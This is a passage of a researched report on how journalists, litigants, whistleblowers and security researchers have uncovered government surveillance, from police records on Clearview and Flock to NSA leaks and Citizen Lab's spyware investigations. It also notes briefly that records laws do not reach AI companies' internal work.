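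Hemisphere continued after it was exposed. In a letter to the attorney general, US senator Wyden (2023) wrote that the White House had suspended its funding for the programme in 2013, but that other federal money kept it running under the name "Data Analytical Services". White House funding resumed in 2017. Anyone who requested records about "Hemisphere" after 2013 could easily have missed documents that used the new name.

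Wyden attached a White House paper about the programme that shows how unreliable an official document can be. According to the paper, audits ensured that the service was "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations". But the officials who administered the funding told Wyden's staff that searches did not have to concern drugs. The paper's funding table also begins in 2009, although the inspector general found that the White House drug policy office had provided about $1 million in 2007. Wyden could spot the first contradiction because his staff had questioned the officials, which someone who only receives a document usually cannot do.

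### Clearview AI

Researchers found Clearview AI, a face recognition company, through a planned survey of police forces, whereas Hendricks had found Hemisphere by accident. Martinez (2019), in *Facial Recognition*, asked the Atlanta police for contracts, invoices, marketing material, training documents and non-disclosure agreements. He worked for Open the Government, a transparency group that was running the project with the records website MuckRock. His request named three suppliers, not including Clearview, but also covered "any other company" that provided such services. Without that phrase, the request would not have revealed tools from unknown suppliers.

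Martinez filed the request on 2 July 2019 and asked for an answer within the three business days that Georgia law required. The police provided the records on 8 November, after repeated reminders. MuckRock found in one of them an estimate that 200 agencies were using Clearview. Emails from Clifton, New Jersey, showed that officers liked being able to search for people in the field without telling them. Other records showed police running searches for forces elsewhere, so a force could benefit from the tool without its own contract.

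That November, Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, got a tip about the company. In a book extract in Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023), she recalls that her source had found a confidential legal memo written for Clearview. According to the memo, the company had copied billions of photos from the public web, and more than 200 law enforcement agencies used its app. Clearview was selling to police across the country while trying to keep its existence secret.

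By the time Hill's report appeared in January 2020, court papers from a Florida robbery case had also named Clearview, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020). DW also reported that when a reporter asked an officer to run the reporter's picture, Clearview contacted the officer to ask whether they were talking to the media. The company could evidently see its customers' searches, so it held information about police activity that a records request to the police might not uncover.

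The documents were strong evidence that police used Clearview, but they did little to show that it worked. The memo included the company's claim of 98.6 per cent accuracy and its lawyer's assurance that the app returned "fast and accurate" results. Clearview later told the *Times* that it found a match up to 75 per cent of the time. The figures may measure different things, and neither came from an independent test.

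Requests to other forces took longer. In New York, the Legal Aid Society asked for police records on Clearview in February 2020 and had to sue to get them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Emails Between NYPD and Clearview AI Obtained by FOIL Request Prompt Questions*.

### How rarely police told defendants about face recognition

*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) examined how often defendants learned that police had used face recognition in their cases. Reporters spent six months requesting records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using the technology. More than 40 provided some data, and 30 of those supplied incident reports and arrest warrants, covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters then searched court files for any mention of the software and contacted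 defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority had not known that police had used it.

Officers who used face recognition often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a human source. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result carried the message "Please do not document this investigative lead". In Louisiana, a sheriff's detective swore that a "credible source" had identified Quran Reid, but the source was a face recognition program. Reid spent six days in jail over thefts in a state he said he had never visited. The case collapsed after his lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole and the thief did not.

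The clearest figures came from Miami because its police had kept detailed search logs since 2020. Over four years they ran 2,500 searches, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only one in 16 of the people arrested had learned that police used the software. The county's chief public defender did not know which of his clients were affected until the *Post* showed him a list.

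These figures do not give a national rate, because the sample included only departments that had admitted using face recognition, and most of those did not supply arrest records. Departments with worse practices may well have been less willing to answer. The figures could also overstate how often defendants were not told. The *Post* could not reach every defendant, so a few more may have known, and Miami police said that some searches were only meant to find a known suspect's social media accounts. Still, the gap in Miami is too large to be explained by the few defendants the *Post* did not reach. After seeing the findings, Miami police and prosecutors said they would require clearer disclosure.

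### Flock's search logs

Contracts show that a police force has a tool, and usage logs can show what officers do with it. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that read licence plates, and its customers can search one another's cameras. Officers have to enter a reason for each search. The system also records searches by outside forces, so a small department's log can contain searches from all over the country.

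Researchers requested such a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and shared it with reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published in May 2025, described more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that were for federal agencies or had a possible immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO", which refers to ICE's deportation branch. According to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*, the log covered June 2024 to early May 2025, and Illinois law prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement.

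ICE had no formal contract with Flock, so a search of ICE's purchasing records would have found nothing. ICE obtained the data by asking local police for help.

Reporters elsewhere could also use the Danville log. The Atlanta Community Press Collective found searches by five Atlanta-area police agencies in it (*Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement*, 2025). 404 Media reported that logs from California showed police had searched for vehicles in connection with an "immigration protest" and had illegally shared data with forces in other states (*California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*).

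Flock introduced safeguards to help police forces keep their data from federal agencies. But 404 Media's *Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* used newer logs to show that searches on ICE's behalf continued in 2026.

The total of 4,000 is approximate because a log contains only what officers choose to enter. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that some officers typed "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason and the system accepted it. The count would not include an immigration search logged with a vague reason.

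Publicity then made the logs less informative. Several police forces released logs without redacting the licence plates, and the campaigner Cris van Pelt put the data on a searchable website, HaveIBeenFlocked. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the site covered more than 2.3 million plates. A police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*.

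In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names and licence plates from the version of its logs that records searches by other forces, according to an officer's message quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. It also replaced the free-text reason for each search with a menu. The company had a fair argument for hiding plates, since publishing them exposed both active investigations and people police had merely looked up. But the menu removed the kind of detail that had revealed the immigration searches. A records law gives the public access to whatever documents exist, and here a private supplier decided what those documents would contain.

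### Tools that cities did not pay for

Purchasing rules are mainly meant to prevent waste and favouritism in public spending. A city that buys an expensive system usually has to invite bids or justify the contract, and elected officials may have to approve the purchase. The city may be able to adopt a free tool without any of these steps.

For about six years from 2012, New Orleans police used predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from past data. The software, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, mapped connections between people and predicted who was likely to commit or suffer violence. Palantir provided it free as part of the mayor's programme to reduce murders. The city treated the arrangement as philanthropy, so it never went through public procurement. The Verge revealed the arrangement in February 2018, and council members told the publication they had not known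 about it. The city let the agreement lapse soon afterwards.

In January 2016 a company called Persistent Surveillance Systems began flying a small plane over Baltimore for the city's police. Its cameras photographed a wide area continuously, so analysts could start from a crime and follow people or cars backwards and forwards in time. The philanthropists Laura and John Arnold paid for the flights through a local charitable foundation, so the police did not need the city's spending board to approve a contract. *Bloomberg Businessweek* revealed the programme that August.

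Baltimore police tried aerial surveillance again in 2020, with largely the same technology and donors as in 2016, including the Arnolds. This time they announced the flights and the spending board voted on them, so opponents knew what to challenge. Campaigners sued before the planes took off, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

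A third programme used cameras that Project NOLA, a non-profit organisation, runs on private homes and businesses in New Orleans. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that for about two years the network had been comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list and sending alerts to police officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to look for particular suspects in serious crimes, and required them to report each use to the council. The *Post* linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, none of which appeared in those reports. The police had paused the alerts that April, while the newspaper was investigating.

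Publicly funded programmes can also avoid review if the money comes through an unusual channel. Wyden explained that if the DEA had paid for Hemisphere directly, the Justice Department would have had to carry out and publish a privacy assessment. Instead, the money came through a regional anti-drug grant programme, which did not trigger that requirement.

### Ordinances and official inventories

Records requests depend on someone asking, but some places require police to announce their surveillance tools in advance. Santa Clara County in California passed an early ordinance of this kind in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco have similar ones. A department typically has to publish a policy for a tool and get the elected council's approval before acquiring it. The better ordinances also cover gifts and borrowed equipment, so a free tool like Palantir's would need a vote.

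Such laws can work when police comply. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the *Post* documents showing that they had disclosed every use of face recognition since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022. But police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got around local bans on the technology by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. A city's ban does not bind police in the next city. The New Orleans ordinance had a similar weakness, because the council relied on the police to report their own use.

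The US government publishes lists of its uses of AI. A 2020 executive order required most federal agencies to compile annual inventories, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory for 2025, published in January 2026, has more than 200 entries. It revealed that the Japanese company NEC supplied Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by photographing their faces. It also confirmed that ICE used Palantir's AI to process tips from the public.

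But the inventory came late. Officers had been using Mobile Fortify since the previous spring, and 404 Media had reported on it in June 2025, using leaked emails. The inventory also lists tools rather than individual uses, so readers could not learn from it how many faces officers had scanned or how often the app was wrong. Agencies do not have to list classified or otherwise sensitive uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed had gaps or errors.

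### Why these laws do not reach inside AI companies

Records laws apply to public bodies, so a citizen can request emails between the Atlanta police and Clearview from the police but not from the company. Clearview's contracts and legal briefings became public because police forces had copies.

Companies that build frontier models also sell to the government, and reporters can request the contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The contracts may show what a company agreed to supply and on what terms, although the government may withhold classified information and trade secrets. A public dispute can reveal such terms faster. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance,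 which became widely known when the Pentagon tried to remove the restriction.

Even a complete contract would cover only the systems the government receives. It would not normally reveal that the developer was using a newer model on its own computers to write code or train a successor. The developer probably has better records of that work than the Danville police had of their plate searches, but no public body holds a copy. Outsiders have no right to see the developer's records unless another law requires the company to report.

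## Insiders: the exposure of mass surveillance by intelligence agencies

Public-records laws also do little to help outsiders learn about intelligence agencies, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents. Most people these agencies monitor never face a trial where they could ask questions. The American public therefore learned about the largest surveillance programmes of the 2000s mainly from people who had worked on or near them. Some of them brought documents, while others could only describe what they knew.

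### The wiretapping story that waited a year

In 1978, after scandals over spying on protesters, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It generally required the government to get approval from a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, before wiretapping people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to bypass that court to intercept the international calls and emails of people in the country whom it linked to al-Qaeda.

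*The New York Times* revealed the programme on 16 December 2005 in an article reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes as *The New York Times, by James Risen and Eric Lichtblau*. Nearly a dozen current and former officials had spoken anonymously because they were worried about the programme's legality and oversight. They said the NSA was monitoring up to 500 people in the United States at any time. Defenders of the programme said the agency needed to move quickly, although the court could approve emergency wiretaps within hours and had rejected very few applications.

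The reporters had been ready to publish much of this a year earlier. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, first contacted Lichtblau in the spring of 2004, according to HuffPost. Shortly before the presidential election that autumn, the White House warned that the story could have catastrophic results, and the paper's editors held it back. Bill Keller, then the executive editor, later said officials had assured the paper that everyone involved was satisfied the programme was legal.

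WGBH (2014) describes how the story was revived. Risen put his reporting into a book due out in early 2006, which would have revealed the programme before his newspaper did. The paper's Washington bureau chief had to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the publisher to read the manuscript. Keller maintains that the book was not the deciding factor in publishing the story, and that further reporting had revealed serious legal disagreements within the administration. Several of his colleagues said the book affected both the decision to publish and its timing.

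The officials' accounts established that the programme existed, and Bush acknowledged it in a radio address the next day. But readers could not check the details. In an internal memorandum, *CI-030-05 Close Out* (2005), NSA staff judged that the article mixed accurate and inaccurate information. That assessment became public only in 2015.

Warrantless surveillance continued after it was exposed. In January 2007 the surveillance court issued orders that brought the programme under its authority, and in 2008 Congress created a broader power, Section 702. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without showing a judge probable cause for each target. The court approves only the general procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' information.

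### Mark Klein and Room 641A

Mark Klein had recently retired as an AT&T technician when he read the *Times* article, according to Gizmodo. On 20 January 2006 he rang the doorbell at EFF's San Francisco office, Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*. He brought more than a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables, which EFF describes as authenticated.

Klein's job had included connecting internet circuits to optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable to make two copies of the data. One copy continued to its destination, and the other went to Room 641A, a locked room in AT&T's San Francisco building. One table listed the connections between the splitter cabinet on the seventh floor and a cabinet in the secret room on the sixth. Another listed the room's equipment, including a traffic-analysis machine made by Narus. In CorpWatch's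 *US: AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, Klein inferred from the number 3 in the room's internal name that AT&T had similar rooms in other cities.

The documents were strong evidence that AT&T was copying whole streams of internet traffic, a practice the *Times* article had not described. They did not show what the NSA did with the copies, and Klein had not operated the equipment in the room. In 2015 a judge in *Jewel v. NSA*, one of EFF's later lawsuits, ruled that Klein could therefore only speculate about what was processed there and why.

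EFF first used the documents in a lawsuit against AT&T. The government joined the case and asked the court to dismiss it to protect state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused in July 2006, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*. The Justice Department had reviewed Klein's papers and decided not to classify them, so it could not easily argue that they were secret. But in 2008 Congress gave phone companies retroactive immunity, which ended the case before any court ruled on whether the copying was legal.

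### Complaints through official channels

Several officials had tried to raise concerns inside the government. One who worked on the wiretapping programme told the *Times* he had taken his doubts about its legality to a congressional official, without result. People looked the other way, he said, "because they didn't want to know what was going on". In 2003, after a secret briefing, Senator John Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer.

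A complaint from Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the surveillance court's presiding judge, had more effect. She was concerned that the Justice Department was using information from the warrantless programme to obtain warrants from her court. Unlike the other critics, she could refuse the government warrants it needed. Her objections helped persuade the administration to suspend parts of the programme in 2004, and the Justice Department audited it for the first time, but the public still did not learn of it.

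A group of NSA veterans fared much worse. In September 2002 William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, who had left the agency, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general with Diane Roark, a congressional aide. They said the NSA had wasted money on a data-analysis system called Trailblazer and rejected a cheaper one with better privacy protections. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave evidence to the investigators, whose report supported much of the complaint about waste.

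In 2007 FBI agents looking for the *Times*'s sources searched the homes of all five, although none of them had been a source. Drake had given a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information that he said was unclassified. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, but the case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. The FBI also searched Tamm's home and investigated him for years without charging him.

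Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, later cited Drake's treatment as a reason to go to the press. He has said he first raised concerns with colleagues and superiors. In 2014 the NSA released one email in which he asked its lawyers which kinds of legal authority took precedence, and said it had found no complaint from him. Snowden and the agency still disagree about what he told people in person.

### Snowden's documents

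Snowden gave documents to journalists working for *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. He avoided *The New York Times* because it had held back the wiretapping story.

The first document, published by *The Guardian* on 5 June 2013, was a surveillance court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. These records were metadata, which included the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a power to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Since 2006 the court had accepted that this power could cover the records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. Readers could see the order for themselves and did not have to trust Snowden or an anonymous official.

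The next day the two newspapers published slides about PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtained emails and other data from internet companies such as Google and Microsoft under Section 702. According to one slide, the NSA collected data "directly from the servers" of these companies, which denied giving it such access. The slides were genuine but imprecise about how the system worked. Later official accounts described a narrower process, in which the government sent the companies identifiers such as email addresses and the companies had to hand over the matching communications.

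### What the surveillance court knew

After Snowden's disclosures, the government released several of the court's secret rulings. They showed that the judges had relied partly on inaccurate descriptions of the programmes when approving them.

The first of these concerned phone records, which the court had let the NSA collect in bulk on condition that analysts searched only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. But the agency also kept an "alert list" and automatically compared it with new records every day. From August 2006 it told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the required standard. In March 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) found that this was untrue. On 15 January that year, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers and other identifiers on the list had approval.

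The NSA blamed a misunderstanding. One of its lawyers had drafted the description and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected it. The agency added that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. It also said some staff had thought the rules covered only "archived" data, an explanation the judge said "strains credulity". In a separate incident in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard.

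The judge wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor such a large programme, and no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. The court still let collection continue, but restricted access to the records until the NSA showed that it could follow the rules (Homan, 2014).

A second ruling, in October 2011, concerned internet data that the NSA took from the cables carrying traffic between networks. The government had led the court to believe that this "upstream" collection gathered individual messages to, from or about a target. In May 2011, the government disclosed that the equipment took whole "transactions", which could contain several messages, such as the contents of an inbox on someone's screen. If one message mentioned a target, the NSA could receive all of them, including emails between Americans who had nothing to do with the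 target.

The NSA gathered more than 13 million transactions in the first half of 2011. Its staff reviewed a random sample of 50,440 by hand, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded from the results that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, though the judge could not determine the exact number. He found that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles of communications violated both the statute and the Constitution. He also noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. Lawfare reports that the court approved revised rules the following month, which among other changes cut how long the data was kept by default from five years to two. The public did not see the ruling until August 2013 (Savage, 2017, *NSA Declassifies Internet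 Surveillance Files from 2011 Case*).

The court was willing to criticise the NSA, and its rulings forced changes. But in both cases it learned of the problem from the government, which had given it inaccurate information for more than two years. It normally heard only the government's side and had no investigators of its own to inspect the agency's systems. Its supervision therefore depended on NSA staff understanding those systems and the agency describing them honestly.

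### What Congress knew

Some members of Congress knew about the phone records but could not tell anyone. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly".

Clapper apologised that June in a letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Clapper, 2013), calling his answer "clearly erroneous". He explained that he had been thinking about the content of communications and had not thought of the phone records. He wrote that his staff had admitted the mistake to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but that he could not correct it publicly until the government had declassified the programme. Wyden said in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013)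 that he had sent the question a day in advance and had offered Clapper's office a chance to amend the answer. The advance notice makes Clapper's explanation harder to accept, though he could still have misunderstood the question.

Clapper's defenders argue he cannot have meant to deceive the committee, because its members already knew the truth. Lawfare points out that Wyden knew the answer and had put Clapper in a position where even declining to reply would have hinted at the secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* accepts that the senators were not deceived but holds them partly responsible for misleading the public. The senators could have announced that the hearing record contained errors without revealing the programme, but did not. Snowden later said Clapper's statements had helped motivate him, according to Texas Public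 Radio (2013).

### *Clapper v. Amnesty International*

A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued over Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008, arguing that it was unconstitutional. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the NSA was likely to monitor, such as the relatives of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

A US federal court can hear a case only if the person suing has "standing", which requires an actual or imminent injury caused by the conduct they are challenging. In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for a 5–4 majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending". He counted five things that would all have to happen before the challengers suffered one:

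1. The government would decide to target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 instead of one of its other surveillance powers.
3. The surveillance court would approve its procedures.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The challengers would be parties to the communications it intercepted.

The challengers could not prove any of this because the targets were secret. They also argued that they had already been injured because they had spent money to avoid surveillance, for instance by travelling to speak to people in person. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the challengers' communications. Alito rejected this too, because the burden of proof was on the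 challengers and a terrorist could sue to find out whether he was being watched.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought common sense was enough to show that interception was very likely. Under the older law, the government had already intercepted thousands of calls and emails involving a client of one of the lawyers who sued.

The challengers warned that if they could not sue, nobody could. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court, replied in a brief that the government must notify anyone against whom it intended to use evidence derived from the surveillance (quoted in Reason's *DOJ Stops Hiding Its Use of Warrantless Wiretaps, Making Constitutional Challenges Possible*). A defendant who was notified could then challenge the law. Alito repeated the point in his opinion.

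At that time, no criminal defendant had ever received one, according to The Intercept's *DOJ Still Ducking Scrutiny After Misleading Supreme Court on Surveillance* (2014). Prosecutors told defendants when evidence came from a traditional warrant issued by the surveillance court, but not that Section 702 surveillance might have led to the warrant. As with parallel construction, the defendant saw only the second source. The Justice Department later said prosecutors had not previously considered whether evidence could derive from both kinds of surveillance. Verrilli reportedly learned of the practice only when he questioned prosecutors, and then argued successfully for a change.

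The first notice went to Jamshid Muhtorov, a terrorism suspect in Colorado, on 25 October 2013. Prosecutors had told him about other surveillance twenty months earlier, according to a motion by the ACLU. His co-defendant received no such notice, according to *United States v. Jumaev*, a 2021 appeals ruling. Mohamed Mohamud got his notice ten months after a jury convicted him of attempting to bomb a public event in Oregon. emptywheel quotes a count of five notices by April 2014 and none in the next twenty months. The notices began only after Snowden's leaks had drawn attention to the programme, but the leaks were not the only cause. A senator's public remarks about arrests under Section 702 had already raised questions in December 2012.

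A notice gave Muhtorov standing. In December 2021, however, an appeals court rejected his constitutional challenge and held that the government did not have to show him the classified material behind the surveillance (DLA Piper, 2022).

The leaked Verizon order gave the ACLU stronger evidence in court than the challengers in *Clapper* had, who lost after offering sworn statements about surveillance they had good reason to suspect. The ACLU was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the order, and sued within days of its publication. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. Congress ended the programme in its existing form the following month. The order was less useful to customers of companies it did not name. In August 2015 an appeals court in Washington overturned a ruling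 for customers of Verizon Wireless, a different subsidiary, because they had not adequately shown that the NSA had collected their records.

### How much harm the leaks did

In 2004 officials persuaded the *Times* that its article could wreck an essential programme, and in 2013 they defended the phone-records programme as vital to preventing attacks. Two official reviews with access to classified information later tested the 2013 claim. A panel appointed by President Barack Obama concluded in December 2013 that the phone records had not been essential to preventing any attack. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

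The surveillance court had its own doubts as early as 2009. The government told the court that nearly three years of collection had produced 275 reports to the FBI and cited three new preliminary investigations, which the judge did not find especially significant. In 2020 another appeals court upheld the conviction of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, for sending money to a Somali militant group. Officials had often presented his case as the programme's main success, but the court said the classified record contradicted their public statements about how much the phone records had contributed.

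By contrast, the oversight board judged Section 702 valuable in a second report in July 2014. The NSA had about 89,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2013. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) puts the number at nearly 350,000 in 2025. This growth suggests that publicity did not make the surveillance useless. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the programme was still running that summer under earlier court approvals. The NSA still refuses to estimate how many Americans' communications it collects.

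Snowden's leaks may still have done harm. He took far more than the documents about domestic surveillance, and in 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that most of what he took concerned military and intelligence programmes with no bearing on Americans' privacy. It reported severe damage, but most of the supporting details are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how severe it was. Dean Baquet, who became editor of the *Times* in 2014, told NPR that the episode had made him much more sceptical of official requests not to publish.

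### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

Intelligence agencies now store much of their data on commercial cloud services, and a supplier may not know what is on its computers. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had operated since 2022 and held millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, many of them in a data centre in the Netherlands. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

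In May 2025, months before the *Guardian* report and after protests by employees, Microsoft announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the *Guardian* report, Microsoft said it had not known what kind of data Unit 8200 was storing, and hired a law firm to investigate again. *The Guardian* also reported that senior executives suspected some staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew, so part of the company may have known more than its head office did.

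On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, but its other work for Israel continued. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain, because its privacy commitments prevented it from looking at a customer's content. The investigators had used the company's business records, such as accounts, contracts and emails. The calls were probably no longer in the Netherlands by then, since *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the country within days of the first article.

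## Technical detection by targets and outside researchers

Commercial spyware is harder to hide than recordings on a cloud server because it has to enter the target's phone and often travels through another company's service, such as WhatsApp. Both the phone's owner and that company can look for traces. Outsiders can detect a tool this way only if it operates on systems they control or in ways they can observe. Surveillance aircraft and fake phone masts are also detectable because anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up their signals.

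### The messages to Ahmed Mansoor

On 10 and 11 August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received text messages promising "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. Each contained a link. Attackers had been sending Mansoor spyware since 2011, so he sent the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, instead of opening the links. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) describes the investigation that followed.

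The researchers typed the link into their own iPhone, which ran the same version of Apple's software as Mansoor's. The browser showed a blank page and closed after about ten seconds, while the phone downloaded hidden software. The researchers and the security company Lookout found that the attack exploited three flaws unknown to Apple. The software could record calls, copy messages, switch on the microphone and track the phone's movements. Apple fixed the flaws about ten days after the researchers reported them.

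Citizen Lab identified the software as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells only to governments. It recognised the links at once because it had already mapped the servers behind them. While tracking hackers who targeted critics of the UAE government, its researchers had found a fake news page with a nearly invisible frame that loaded an odd-looking website. They recorded the pattern of that site's server responses, known as a fingerprint, and scanned the internet for servers that responded the same way. They found 237, including the one linked in Mansoor's messages and the two that would have received data from his phone.

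Several clues connected these servers to NSO. The spyware files contained hundreds of labels that included "PegasusProtocol". Old scans also showed that 19 of the 237 addresses had once given a different, distinctive response. The researchers found 83 addresses that had given this response in 2013 and 2014. Domain names registered to NSO later pointed to two of the 83, and a third address had a domain name registered in Herzliya, where NSO is based. This evidence would have been weak by itself, because internet addresses change hands and NSO's domain names pointed to those two addresses only months after the scans recorded the response. It was much stronger combined with the labels and an apparent NSO manual, leaked from a rival company, that described the same method of infection.

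The link to the UAE government was weaker because no server or file identified it as the customer. The UAE was still the likely customer, since only governments could buy Pegasus, flaws like these were very expensive, and the UAE had targeted Mansoor before.

### Attacks that give the target nothing to notice

Mansoor had a suspicious link to forward, but a "zero-click" attack infects a phone without any action by its owner, who may have no reason to seek help. According to Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), NSO could attack iPhones this way from at least 2017 and most Android phones from early 2018. The company whose service carries such an attack is often in the best position to detect it.

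In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its voice-calling feature. According to TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*, a WhatsApp lawyer later explained in court that they did this by placing a fake WhatsApp call to the target's phone. WhatsApp fixed the flaw and traced attacks on about 1,400 devices, a scale no single victim could have seen. Citizen Lab helped it identify more than 100 journalists, activists and other members of civil society among the targets. But WhatsApp's records showed only attempts to deliver NSO Group's spyware, not all of which succeeded, and could not show what NSO's customers took from the phones.

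WhatsApp warned the people affected that October. Apple began sending similar warnings in November 2021, and Reuters soon reported that the recipients included US State Department employees who worked in Uganda or on issues related to it. Apple does not name the attacker in its warnings, so a recipient who wants to know more has to find a specialist and hand over the phone.

### Graphite and the three links

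An investigator who suspects spyware has to establish whether someone attacked the phone, which company made the tool, and which government used it. Investigations of Graphite, a rival to Pegasus, show how the evidence for each differs.

Graphite's maker, Paragon Solutions, was founded in Israel in 2019 and claims to have safeguards against the abuses associated with NSO. In January 2025 WhatsApp said it had warned roughly 90 people that Graphite's operators had targeted them. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) then combined a map of Paragon's servers with examinations of victims' phones, and looked closely at Italy and Canada. According to Deibert's *Paragon's Spyware* (2025), Paragon's US chairman replied that a summary of the report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify any.

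On 29 April 2025 Apple warned another group of iPhone users, and two European journalists among them let researchers analyse their phones. One was Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news site Fanpage.it, and the other chose to remain anonymous. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) reported evidence confirming "with high confidence" that both had been targeted with Graphite, as quoted in Schneier's *Paragon Spyware Used to Spy on European Journalists*.

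Citizen Lab (2025) told Paragon in a letter that, around the time of infection, one phone had communicated with a server that matched a fingerprint of Paragon's infrastructure, which pointed to Paragon as the vendor. The researchers also reported finding the same iMessage account on every phone they had analysed, which suggested that one customer was responsible for all the attacks but did not identify that customer.

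For NSO, documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit have since confirmed the assumption that attacks using the same account came from the same customer. Amnesty International found that an NSO team called "White Services" created separate accounts and domain names for each customer, so that exposing one operation would not expose the others. This separation also let investigators group victims by customer. In hundreds of cases, Amnesty's laboratory had never seen two customers use the same account or domain. No comparable documents about Paragon are public, so the inference is less certain for Graphite.

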